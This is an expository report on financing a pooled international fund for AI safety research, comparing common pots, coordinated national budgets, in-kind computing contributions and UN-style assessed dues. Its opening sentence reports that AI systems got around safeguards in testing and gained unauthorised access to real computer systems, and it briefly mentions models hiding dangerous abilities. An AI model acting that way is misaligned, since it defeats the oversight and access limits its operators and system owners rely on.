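# How to Finance a Pooled International Fund for AI Safety Research

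## What a shared AI safety research fund would pay for, and who has proposed one

A pooled international fund for AI safety research would collect money from several countries and spend it on research into the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Researchers and policy institutes have proposed versions of it since at least 2023. In September 2026, after AI systems had got around safeguards during testing and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, the leaders of about twenty states asked UN members to explore a new international institution for AI.

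Most of these proposals describe the research but not how to pay for it. International bodies generally raise money through compulsory member dues, pledging rounds every few years, or trust funds to which donors give what they choose. A fund also needs a rule for dividing the cost, and the obvious bases are national income and the size of each country's AI industry or computing power. It also needs a plan for what happens if the United States or China, where most of the leading AI companies are based, pays nothing.

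### AI safety research and the institutes that do it

The term "AI safety" is used loosely. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, governments at a summit in Britain defined it as a scientific field that evaluates, prevents and mitigates risks from advanced AI systems. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, kept to that narrow sense, but other people include weaker systems, or questions of ethics and bias. CSIS split the field into technical and process-based work. Technical work covers finding out why a model behaves as it does (assurance), making it hold up under adverse conditions (robustness), and designing it to do what its makers intended (specification). Process-based work covers how companies build, test, monitor and document what they release.

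A fund would pay mainly for salaries and computing time. The research produces mostly knowledge and tools. Chatham House, the London policy institute, lists examples such as benchmarks of model robustness, auditing tools, and datasets for detecting harmful biases.

Governments already do some of this in-house through AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI systems and study their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two at the 2023 summit, and Japan, Singapore and the European Union followed in early 2024. CSIS says that the institutes do basic technical research, test companies' models before release, and write guidance for industry and the public sector, and that a single government body rarely combines these jobs.

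Several of these institutes no longer have "safety" in their names. The British one is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, according to the trade publication MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026), though it still evaluates the most advanced models for the federal government. The consortium of more than 280 organisations around the American institute was also renamed in May 2026, and its tasks now include promoting American AI technology. Reading much into these changes alone would be speculative, but they suggest that Washington would scrutinise a joint fund for "safety" more closely than it would have in 2023.

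The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched it in Seoul in May 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and the members first met in San Francisco that November. Germany and Italy signed the founding statement, but neither became a member in its own right. China is not a member. After a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, the network took its present name and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

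The joint work of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes has so far been about testing. In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran Llama 3.1 405B through the same three public tests, which covered mathematical word problems, reading comprehension and multilingual general knowledge. According to Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, the teams recorded their choices, such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers, so that they could see how differences in method affected the results. A second exercise, in February 2025, checked how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it and six other members took part; the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation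 AI models* (2025) does not list the United States as a participant. The third exercise, described in the same department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), tested agents, which are AI systems that plan a course of action and use tools to carry it out. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

In February 2026 the members set out eight points of agreement on how to run evaluations, listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. For instance, evaluators should fix their objective before they start and give others enough detail to repeat the test. The first full guidance document followed in July, around a meeting in Seoul. The members will next work on further guidance, particularly on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*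 (2026).

The members pool methods and staff time, but neither of UK AISI's accounts mentions a common budget. One question the members left open in February was what an evaluator should prioritize when money, people and time are short. The French institute wrote a paper on it for the July meeting.

### Why each state would rather let the others pay

In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that people cannot easily be kept from using. A stable climate is the standard example. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that much of the knowledge from safety research is also a public good. A published method for detecting that a model is hiding a dangerous ability helps Kenya as much as Japan, whichever of them paid for it. The money, computing power and specialists needed for the research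 are not public goods, because using them on one project leaves less for others.

An example with invented figures shows the problem. Four states can each put $10 million into shared safety research, and every $10 million of research brings each state benefits worth $4 million, whether or not it paid.

| States that pay | Benefit to every state | Net result for a payer | Net result for a non-payer |
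|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | n/a | $0 |
| 1 | $4m | −$6m | +$4m |
| 2 | $8m | −$2m | +$8m |
| 3 | $12m | +$2m | +$12m |
| 4 | $16m | +$6m | n/a |

A state that pays spends $10 million and gets $4 million back from its own contribution, whatever the others do, so on a narrow view of its interest it does better by staying out. If all four states reason like that, nobody pays and each misses out on a net gain of $6 million. In general, if each of *n* states can make a contribution that costs it *c* and gives every state a benefit of *b*, this problem arises whenever *b* is smaller than *c* but *n* times *b* is larger.

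The table also shows that a group of *k* payers comes out ahead when *k* times *b* exceeds *c*. Here that takes three states, so the fund can do without the fourth. Because two payers are too few, a state may promise to pay only if enough others do.

Real states differ in size, which makes the problem less severe. If one of the four gained $12 million from each $10 million of research, it would pay even if no other state did, and the other three would benefit for free. Blomquist and colleagues, following the economist Mancur Olson, call actors in this position a privileged group, and they think great powers may be one for some parts of AI safety. So the theory predicts some research, but too little. They also warn that great powers acting separately may intensify the race between them.

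A more awkward objection is that some safety work also makes AI systems more capable, or requires very capable systems. States then have a reason to keep results to themselves, and a result kept secret is no longer a public good. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Ho, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and ten co-authors, suggests publishing the findings that matter for safety and letting member states own other commercially valuable inventions jointly or license them cheaply. That would also give states a selfish reason to join. The public-good argument looks strongest for test methods, benchmarks and tools for checking other people's claims, and weakest for work that applies only to one company's model.

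Blomquist and colleagues also worry that if safety becomes everyone's responsibility, the companies and states that build the most powerful systems may find it easier to avoid theirs. This is a fair concern, and it bears on who should pay and whether a country's contribution should rise with the size of its AI industry.

### The proposals, and what they leave out

Ho and colleagues described four possible institutions, including an AI Safety Project modeled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion experiment. The Project would have a large supply of computing power, its own engineers, and agreements with AI companies for access to their models. Leading researchers would work there together on making advanced systems reliable and harder to misuse. Ho and colleagues expected governments already worried about the risks, such as the American and British,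 to start it with AI companies and civil society groups, though this now looks less realistic for the American government. They wanted a broad membership in the long run.

They argue in a footnote that safety is a public good that may be underfunded by default, and that the Project would be a place for collective contributions. They do not discuss how states would contribute or how much. They are also unsure that the Project is the best approach. It might draw safety researchers away from the companies that have the newest systems, and those companies might refuse access for fear that somebody would copy their models. A fund that gives grants to researchers where they already work would largely avoid the first problem but would still face the second.

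Chatham House's discussion of a similar "CERN for AI" comes closest to naming a way to raise the money. CERN's founding convention provides for direct contributions from governments. Chatham House credits this, along with CERN's legal status as an intergovernmental organisation, with shielding the laboratory from political pressure better than even national laboratories are shielded. Each of CERN's 23 member states has one vote. Chatham House's discussion does not include a scale setting the percentage each government would owe. It also stops well short of endorsing such a body, warning that it might prove too expensive, too cumbersome or unnecessary, and that tension between the United States and China would make it hard to found.

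The boldest proposal came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, agreed in Venice in September 2024, called for "a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds" that should grow to "a significant fraction of global AI research and development expenditures". The funds would pay for basic safety research and for verification methods, which would let a state check a developer's claims about its model, and perhaps one day another state's claims, without seeing private data or trade secrets.

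IDAIS is not quite consistent about who should pay. In one passage, it says a wide range of governments and philanthropists should fund the research, to keep it independent. In another, it says states, philanthropists, corporations and experts should make the funds possible. It does not put a number on the "significant fraction" or say who would hold the money, how donors would pledge it, or how states would split the cost.

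Other designs would have states build AI jointly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes one for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory. The laboratory would do safety research, and it alone could develop models trained with more than 10^23 operations. Above a second, higher threshold, all development would stop. The review gives no budget for the laboratory. It recommends a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could halt dangerous projects, which would turn something like NAAIMES into a regulator, with a regulator's costs.

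Blomquist and colleagues expect the public-good framework to suggest funding mechanisms, based on precedents from climate policy and public health, but deliberately advocate no particular one. By 2026 heads of government were calling for joint action, but they mainly proposed sharing standards, test results and warnings. Some joint funding already exists, for example through the UK's Alignment Project, a grant scheme with several public and private backers.

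### Where governments stood in December 2026

The first of two texts from that autumn is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on the website of the President of Finland. On 21 September its signatories were the president of the European Commission and leaders or ministers from 20 states: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and South Korea were not on the list.

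The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross agreed thresholds of capability. They do not list research among its tasks. Providing access to scientific capacity in every region would be expensive, but the signatories commit no money to it.

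The second text followed on 9 November, when President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered governments and AI companies in Paris, with some taking part by video. Nine states signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), as published by the Government of the Netherlands the next day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary attended, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The French presidency calls the same text the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), and the press uses both names.

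The Paris signatories go further than the September ones on practical matters. They promise a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, a public repository for non-sensitive evaluation findings, and better incident reporting, and they recognise a role for NAAIMES in making results comparable. All of this needs staff and computing power, but the declaration sets no budget and does not specify who would pay. It mentions adequate resources only in relation to the companies' internal governance.

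The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The French presidency's communiqué set out neither a timetable nor penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Both texts remain open to new signatures. Libnanews adds that the British government intends to put AI high on the agenda when it chairs the G20, which includes both the United States and China, in 2027.

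### The example fund and four tests

A notional fund that needs $100 million a year for safety research makes it easier to compare ways of raising the money. Its eleven members would be the nine states that belong to NAAIMES in their own right (the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Canada, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Kenya), plus Germany and China. The table shows where each stood on the lists as first published.

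| State | In NAAIMES | Signed the Call for Control | Signed the Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | yes | no | no |
| China | no | no | no |
| Japan | yes | no | yes |
| Germany | only through the EU | yes | no |
| United Kingdom | yes | no | yes |
| France | yes | no | yes |
| Canada | yes | yes | yes |
| South Korea | yes | no | no |
| Australia | yes | yes | no |
| Singapore | yes | yes | no |
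| Kenya | yes | yes | no |

Only Canada signed both texts. Seven others signed one, and the United States, China and South Korea signed neither. Signing a declaration costs nothing, so eight is a generous estimate of how many of the eleven would pay into a fund now.

A financing method must first raise enough money. Split equally, $100 million would come to about $9.1 million for each of the eleven, or $12.5 million for each of the eight signatories. Kenya could not reasonably be asked to pay as much as the United States, so the fund needs a scale of contributions that still adds up to $100 million. The method should also let the fund grow. Even if IDAIS's "significant fraction" meant only 1 per cent, $100 million would correspond to worldwide AI research spending of $10 billion, and actual spending is far higher.

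Predictable money matters almost as much, because research teams need to know that they will have salaries in the third year as well as the first. Suppose the fund awards $100 million of new three-year grants every year and pays each grant in three equal instalments. From the third year on, it pays out $100 million a year and ends each year owing another $100 million, made up of two thirds of that year's grants and one third of the previous year's. It can promise that money only if it can count on future income.

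The third test is whether the fund is independent of its payers, so that no single one could stop or steer a project by threatening to withhold its share. The fund's researchers would examine products of companies in the member states, and some findings will be unwelcome to the payers. IDAIS would protect the fund's independence through a wide mix of donors, and Chatham House through direct government contributions and equal votes. The choice between these matters more if companies contribute, because their money would enlarge the fund but bring the risk of capture by big technology firms that Chatham House describes.

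Last, the fund must be able to survive without a large payer. On any scale that follows income or AI activity, the United States and China would owe the most, and neither has signed anything that points towards a fund. Either could decline to join, withdraw later, or remain a member without paying. A refusal to join is the easiest to handle, because the founders can set a smaller budget or larger shares from the start. If a member stops paying in the third year, the fund cannot honour grants it has already promised.

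## One common pot, coordinated national budgets, or contributions in kind

Where the money is held partly determines whether a grant survives a missed payment. If Kenya has already paid its share into a joint account, a cut to its budget doesn't affect this year's grants, but if it has only promised to pay its own researchers, the cut affects them and everyone who works with them. International research bodies use both arrangements, several in between, and some in which no money changes hands.

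### Degrees of pooling

In a common pot, funders pay into one account and a central office pays the winning teams. *Distribution and monitoring of funds*, a guide from the European research funders' support service ERA-LEARN, adds that funders must accept the choices of a joint body that picks the best proposals, whatever the researchers' nationality or place of residence. Governments find this condition the hardest to accept, and it means a country can pay in and get no grants back.

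In a virtual common pot, funders publish one call for proposals and rank the proposals together, but they have no joint account. Each funder pays its own researchers directly and monitors how they spend the money, as ERA-LEARN describes. Mixed mode adds some shared money to the national budgets. In ERA-LEARN's *Mixed funding mode*, that money comes from the European Union.

Task sharing needs no call. Participants agree on a programme of work, and each does part of it at its own expense. An in-kind contribution can look the same, since the country also supplies staff or equipment instead of cash. But unlike work done under task sharing, an in-kind contribution has to be priced, because it pays off part of a fixed share that the country owes a joint body.

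### One team from three countries

Suppose Canada, Japan and Kenya hold a joint call for research on whether safety tests work in languages other than English. Canada and Japan offer $4 million each and Kenya offers $1 million. The panel finds three proposals worth funding and ranks them. Each project has a Canadian team that needs $1.2 million, a Japanese team that needs $1.2 million and a Kenyan team that needs $0.6 million. Together the projects would cost $9 million, the same as the countries' combined offer.

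| Arrangement | Who signs with the researchers | Who pays them | Projects that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common pot | The central office | The central office | 3 |
| Virtual common pot | Each country's funder, with its own team | Each country's funder | 1 |
| Mixed mode, with a 10% reserve | Each country's funder, with its own team | Each country's funder, with the reserve filling gaps | 3 |
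| Common pot, partly in kind | The central office | The central office, partly in computing time | 2 |
| Task sharing | Nobody; the institutes sign with one another | Each institute pays its own staff | No ranked list |

The virtual pot does badly because Kenya's money runs out early. The first project uses $0.6 million of Kenya's $1 million, leaving $0.4 million. The second also needs $0.6 million from Kenya, so it fails for lack of $0.2 million. The third fails for the same reason, and $6 million of the $9 million stays in national budgets.

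Kenya could find more money, or its team could do less work. The Canadians and Japanese could also go ahead without Kenya, but joint calls often require more than two countries. The Belmont Forum, which funds research on environmental change, requires partners from at least three countries in each proposal. *ERA-Nets and JPIs*, a guide to European joint calls from the German university TU Dresden, gives three partners from three countries as the normal minimum.

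If each country in mixed mode puts a tenth of its money into a reserve, the reserve holds $0.9 million and Kenya has $0.9 million left for its own teams. Together these cover the $1.8 million that the three Kenyan teams need, so all the projects go ahead. Canada and Japan each pay $0.4 million to researchers in Kenya, which some national funders may not be allowed to do.

The in-kind row assumes that Canada pays half its share, $2 million, in computing time. The total is still $9 million on paper. But if each project needs $2.5 million for salaries and $0.5 million for computing, the three need $7.5 million in cash and the fund has only $7 million. The third project stops because the fund is $0.5 million short of cash, while $1 million of computing time goes unused.

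Task sharing does not involve funding proposals from a ranked list. If Kenya's institute runs short of resources, its part of the work goes undone unless the other participants take it over.

Real calls vary more. Funders can skip a blocked project and fund a lower-ranked one that has no Kenyan partner. This spends more of the money, but on weaker research, and it shuts out teams from the countries with the smallest budgets.

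### Joint calls in practice

The Belmont Forum runs something close to a worldwide virtual common pot. *Evaluation of the Belmont Forum* (Vermeer, Vignola-Gagné and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Forum's members, mostly national research funders, judge proposals together, but each pays under its own rules and none has to fund researchers abroad. Some members fund researchers abroad where their mandates allow it, which often lets more researchers from poorer countries take part.

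By 2020 the Forum had awarded more than €150 million to 132 projects with scientists in 73 countries. Vermeer and colleagues judged the scientific impact of this research similar to that of work funded by the European Research Council, which is known for excellent research. So coordinated national budgets can pay for good science. But the Forum commissioned the evaluation, and citation counts for funded projects don't account for good proposals that were rejected because one country had run out of money.

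The Forum also looks cheap to run. Its secretariat cost 4 to 5 per cent of the money in its calls. In the evaluators' experience, running costs are 7 to 10 per cent for an ordinary national programme and 12 to 15 per cent for a complicated one. The Forum's figure was low partly because members bore the full cost of selecting projects and administering grants, and they could not tell the evaluators how much they spent. A common pot would bring that work into the central office. For the example fund of $100 million a year, $12 million to $15 million is therefore a more cautious estimate of running costs than $4 million or $5 million.

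The secretariat depended on in-kind help. It had a director, two full-time fellows from the US National Science Foundation, and four people on loan from other members for a fifth of their time each. The foundation thus supplied more than half of the staff time. Vermeer and colleagues called the arrangement unsustainable and recommended five or six full-time posts, costing about €800,000 a year in cash or in kind. They suggested that richer members might pay higher fees. For a safety fund, I would want the people who run the calls to be on the fund's own payroll from the start, so that it could not lose most of its staff when one member withdrew.

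The European Union has better records of the gaps, because its calls add EU money to national budgets and it tracks what goes unspent. Gøtke, Amanatidou and colleagues (2016) reported to the European Commission, in *Analysis of ERA-NET Cofund actions under Horizon 2020*, that on average about 18 per cent of that money was never used under a scheme that ran until 2013. Usually this was because some countries' researchers won too few places in successful teams to use up their national budgets. Other countries had more successful researchers than they could pay for, and both problems can occur in the same call.

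The next scheme was larger. Its first 27 networks planned to spend €728.5 million, of which the Commission would provide about 30 per cent, and an average call had 16 countries. Gøtke and colleagues describe how three of the networks tried to close the gaps:

- E-Rare-3, on rare diseases, studied which countries had run out of money in earlier calls and which had money left over. It encouraged teams to include partners from the second group, and some funders raised their budgets partway through. It paid for 19 of the 21 projects that its reviewers recommended.
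- WaterWorks 2014, on water, used 94 per cent of the money that its members had committed. About 11 per cent of the funding went through a real common pot to fill gaps, and at least three countries raised their budgets.
- ERA-HDHL, on diet and health, kept 30 to 50 per cent of the EU money, after management costs, for filling gaps. No country could draw more from this reserve than it spent on projects itself, or more than a quarter of the reserve.

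These are the expert group's examples of good practice, so typical calls probably did worse. Even so, the examples suggest that a modest reserve and some flexibility can save most of the projects that would go unfunded under a purely virtual pot.

The limits on drawing from the reserve matter as much as its size. Under ERA-HDHL's rules, Kenya could draw only a quarter of the $0.9 million reserve in the three-country example, or $225,000. Together with its own $0.9 million, Kenya would have $1.125 million, which is $75,000 short of the $1.2 million that two projects need, so the second project would fail again. This limit is less severe in a call with 16 countries, but a small fund that copied it could defeat the purpose of its reserve.

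A global fund would also need a source for the reserve. In Europe, the reserve comes from the EU budget, which is already a common pot. ERA-HDHL's members shared that EU money but agreed that none of them would have to put national money into a real common pot. The example fund has no equivalent of the EU budget, so some members would have to let part of their contribution cross borders.

### Sharing costs or sharing tasks

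The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, hosts technology collaboration programmes in which countries do energy research together. These programmes show how one legal agreement can allow both pooled money and contributions in kind. In one such agreement, a "Common Fund" is any fund that the programme's executive committee, or an annex to the agreement, sets up to hold participants' money. Each annex covers a piece of work and sets out the payments and other support for it, so a country can pay into one project and contribute only its researchers' time to another.

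In a comment on the IEA's *Template TCP Joint Annex*, the agency's lawyers note that one programme may normally run cost-shared tasks while another has no mechanism for them, and they advise flexibility when the two work together. Another IEA template states that a programme is not a legal entity and so cannot enter into a binding agreement. A network of safety institutes on the same model would need a host with legal standing to hold its money and sign its grants.

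The signatories need not be the bodies that do the research. The IEA's *Implementing Agreements Guiding Principles* allow government organisations and government-designated private entities to sign, and the programmes are open to countries outside the agency. For a safety fund, the same signing rule would let a research council sign for a country whose AI safety institute has no power to give grants.

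### ITER and payment in components

ITER, the fusion experiment in southern France, relies much more heavily on in-kind contributions. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, which left the project in the late 1990s and later rejoined. The EU covers about 45 per cent of the construction cost and the others about 9 per cent each. Members provide roughly nine tenths of this as components.

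Members agreed in advance how much credit each component would earn. If a magnet costs more to make than its credit, the member that supplies it pays the difference. This protects the central organisation from overruns but makes the project's true cost hard to establish, because much of the spending happens inside national programmes.

Contributing in kind appeals to members because their money goes to their own firms, which learn to build parts for fusion reactors. But it complicates the division of labour. Europe and South Korea each make sections of the same vacuum vessel, and Europe and Japan both make the large magnets around it. The central organisation has to fit the parts together, although the suppliers' contracts are with the members' agencies.

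In 2022 ITER disclosed that some vacuum vessel sections did not match the design at the edges where they had to be welded together. In 2024 its management moved the start of research to 2034, replacing a plan for a first experiment in 2025, and estimated the extra cost at about €5 billion. The pandemic, the novelty of the parts and the demands of the French nuclear regulator all played a role in these problems. So did contributions in kind, because a delay in one member's part holds up the others and the central organisation has little power to hurry the supplier.

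Research grants carry less of this risk, because a study of Swahili safety tests does not have to fit together with parts made in other countries. The risk would return if the fund built a shared testing platform, with one country writing the software, another supplying the computers and a third preparing the data.

### Fair return at the European Space Agency

The European Space Agency (ESA) collects cash and signs the contracts itself, so it formally has a common pot. Every member must pay towards the science programme and general running costs in proportion to national income. For optional programmes, such as rockets and Earth observation, each member decides whether to join and how much to pay.

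ESA's founding convention also commits it to fair return. The agency divides a country's share of the contracts by its share of the contributions, and aims for a ratio near 1. In the three-country example, with a common pot, Canada and Japan would each provide 44 per cent of the money and receive 40 per cent, a ratio of 0.9. Kenya would provide 11 per cent and receive 20 per cent, a ratio of 1.8. To bring all three to 1, the fund would have to cut the Kenyan share of at least one project or choose different projects.

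Strict fair return therefore brings back the problem of the virtual pot. ESA softens the rule by counting contracts over several years, so a country whose firms win too little work in one round can catch up later. Fair return also gives members a reason to contribute generously to optional programmes, because they can expect work for their firms in return.

It is hard to say how much fair return a safety fund would need. The three-country example favors Kenya because every team has a Kenyan partner. A fund that chose purely on merit would probably send much of its money to a few countries with large AI research communities, and the others might soon question their contributions. A minimum return, measured over several years and well below 1, would address this concern while restricting merit-based selection less than a strict rule. The public-good argument also gives countries that win few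 grants a reason to contribute, since they can still use the published results.

### What safety institutes can share

A safety institute's budget is national public money, and its mandate may not extend to foreign grants. For the same reason, the Belmont Forum's rules have members fund researchers abroad only if their mandates allow it. An institute that can't make foreign grants could still join a virtual pot or share tasks. If its government wanted to pay into a common pot, the money could come from another ministry or a research council. A joint grant scheme like the UK's Alignment Project is another option.

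Secrecy is harder to overcome. A company may let an institute test a model before release only if the institute agrees to keep the details confidential. An institute may also hold test questions about biological weapons or cyberattacks that would be dangerous to publish and useless once a developer had trained on them. Changing who pays would not make this material easier to share with ten other governments.

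The institutes already share work without sharing money. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), which mentions no joint budget. The two countries will use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting, but only four of the example fund's eleven members belong to Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States.

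A sensible division would be to pay for open work from the common pot and leave confidential testing to task sharing among governments that trust one another. The open work could include test methods, tools for auditing models, and experiments on models whose weights anyone can download, such as Llama 3.1 405B, which the network used in its first joint test. Confidential testing would then depend less on the fund, and a Chinese contribution would not give China access to American or British test material.

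### Pricing computing time

Computing time is the in-kind contribution that governments are most likely to offer, because many of them already own supercomputers. The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is a large current example, though it is a general AI laboratory and not a safety fund. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched it on 2 December 2026. The seven founding states will pool public computing capacity with private investment, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026).

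The states are considering supplying 100 million hours a year for five years on graphics processors, the chips that run most AI work. That equals about 11,400 processors running day and night. Libnanews reports that a public consortium would gather the computing time, and a non-profit laboratory owned by the consortium would hire researchers, choose projects and divide the hours among the projects. This resembles a common pot of computing time. The launch document does not specify how many hours each state would supply or where the machines are.

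The French presidency values the first phase at more than €1 billion, including €800 million over five years from private partners. The private share includes cash, computing time and engineering help, but the communiqué does not break it down. *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*, from Poland's Super Express, attributes more than €800 million to two companies, the American chipmaker AMD and the German firm Schwarz Digits.

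Without the private share, about €200 million remains. If that were the value of the 500 million public hours, each would be worth 40 cents. At €2 an hour, they would be worth €1 billion, as much as the whole announced package. The presidency may have counted differently, but the gap shows how much a headline total can depend on an unpublished hourly price.

The example fund would face the same choice whenever a member offered computing time instead of cash. Suppose that a member owes $10 million a year and offers 5 million GPU hours. With notional prices, the credit could be any of these:

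| Basis for the price | Calculation | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial rent | 5 million hours at $2.00 | $10 million |
| Full cost to the donor, including machines, power and staff | 5 million hours at $1.20 | $6 million |
| Commercial rent, but only for hours the fund uses | 2 million hours at $2.00 | $4 million |
| Extra cost of running machines that would stand idle | 5 million hours at $0.30 | $1.5 million |

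Commercial rent for the hours used is the fairest of the four. It measures what the fund saves and gives the donor no credit for unused time. The fund should reset the price every year. If rents halved by the third year, a fixed price of $2 an hour would give the donor $10 million of credit for computing time that the fund could rent for $5 million. For this reason, ITER's method of fixing credits in advance would work badly for computing time.

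Donated computing hours also differ in quality. Libnanews notes that the usefulness of EFAI's allocation will depend on the machines and on whether researchers can use enough processors together for the most demanding experiments. Hours that a donor can interrupt at any time are less valuable than a guaranteed block. They also leave the donor some power over the fund, because it can switch off the machines in the middle of a project whose findings it dislikes.

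For both reasons, the fund needs a minimum share in cash. In the three-country example, salaries made up five sixths of each project's cost. If the whole example fund had the same mix, it could use at most about $17 million of computing time a year, and the other $83 million would have to be paid in cash.

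## Assessed dues

The example fund would need at least four fifths of its budget in cash, which it could raise by charging its members assessed dues. These are contributions that members must pay by law, divided among them by an agreed scale. The United Nations raises its regular budget this way. That budget, $3.45 billion in 2026, pays for core staff and running costs, and it was short of cash throughout 2025 and 2026.

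### From treaty to payment

A state accepts the duty to pay dues when it ratifies the treaty that makes it a member. The UN Charter, for example, requires every member to contribute to the organisation's expenses. The General Assembly, made up of all 193 members, approves the budget. Every three years it also approves a scale that sets each member's share, based on national income and other economic data. The United States currently owes 22 per cent, China 20 per cent and Japan 6.9 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. The Secretariat, the UN's administrative staff, calculates what each member owes and sends an invoice, which is due within 30 days.

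The last step happens inside each country. In the United States, Congress has to appropriate the money. It usually votes a lump sum for several international bodies, and the administration then decides how much each body gets. The UN cannot collect the money if either Congress or the administration declines to pay.

National law can also limit a country's payments to less than its assessed share. In 1994 Congress capped American payments for UN peacekeeping at 25 per cent of the cost, but the UN now charges the United States 26.15 per cent. On the 2025–26 peacekeeping budget of $5.4 billion, the gap adds about $62 million to the American debt, even if the United States pays everything its law allows.

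A member that owes more than two years' worth of dues loses its vote in the UN General Assembly, which is the main penalty for not paying.

Supporters of dues argue that governments pay legal debts more reliably than they make gifts they reconsider every year. That reliability would let a fund promise researchers several years of salary. Because the members approve one budget together, no donor can choose only the projects it likes. The UN's accounts are a good test of this argument.

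### Who pays, and when

By 30 September 2026, 141 of the 193 UN members had paid their regular dues for the year in full, up from 136 a year earlier. India's delegate gave these figures in The Tribune's *Consistently paid its UN assessments in full, on time* (2026). Only 55 members had paid within the 30 days allowed, and another 65 had paid late but before mid-July, according to JURIST's *HRW report says UN funding crisis from unpaid dues puts human rights* (2026).

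Members still owed $1.46 billion at the end of September, including debts from earlier years. The United States owed $1.31 billion of this, and the other 51 members in arrears together owed about $150 million, less than 5 per cent of a year's budget. Most governments, then, treat dues as a debt and pay them, though often late.

The United States, which is assessed the largest share of the UN's regular budget, paid nothing towards it in 2025, according to *United Nations Budget* by the Better World Campaign, an American group that lobbies for UN funding. All members together owed $760 million at the end of 2024 and a record $1.57 billion a year later, according to UN News' *UN chief warns unpaid dues near $1.6 billion, as budget cuts deepen* (2025). The increase of $810 million is almost exactly the American share of the 2025 budget.

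American payments resumed in 2026. The first two rows of this table are estimates from the UN's totals, and the others are published figures.

| American account with the regular budget | Change | Balance owed |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 (95% of all arrears) | | about $1.49bn |
| Invoice for 2026 (22% of $3.3bn) | +$0.73bn | about $2.22bn |
| Payment in February 2026 | −$0.16bn | |
| Balance on 30 April 2026 | | $2.04bn |
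| Payment on 15 September 2026 | −$0.73bn | $1.31bn |

Arab News' *US pays about $160m of the nearly $4 billion it owes* gives the 95 per cent figure and the February payment. The United Nations' *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time* (2026), a record of a committee meeting, gives the April balance. The United States paid more in 2026 than that year's invoice, so its debt fell slightly. The remaining debt roughly equals the dues it skipped in 2025 plus what it already owed.

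The September payment arrived a week before world leaders met at the General Assembly. According to Reuters' *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute*, a UN spokesperson said the payment removed the risk of the United States losing its vote in 2027. The timing suggests that the threat of losing a vote has some force. But that threat didn't bring in the other $1.31 billion, and a US official had said in August that any payment would depend on continued reforms at the UN.

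China pays its UN dues in full but late. It owed $429 million at the end of April and paid on 1 September, more than six months after the February deadline. Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026) attributes the UN's funding shortage mostly to American withholding and, to a lesser extent, to China's lateness.

Late payment would be much easier for the example fund to cover than non-payment. Suppose the United States and China owed it the same percentages as they owe the UN, and the other nine members paid their $58 million in January. The fund spends about $8.3 million a month, so this money would last until the end of July. If China paid on 1 September and the United States two weeks later, a reserve of about $9 million would cover the gap. If the United States never paid, the fund would have to find $22 million elsewhere every year.

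The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a treaty body with a budget of $91 million a year, is close in size to the example fund. In November 2026 it was missing a quarter of that budget, largely because of unpaid US dues, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). As of October, the United States had paid a fifth of the €17 million it owed for the year. The OPCW had used up an €8 million reserve, which would have been ample if a member had paid late but was too small when one withheld more than €13 million.

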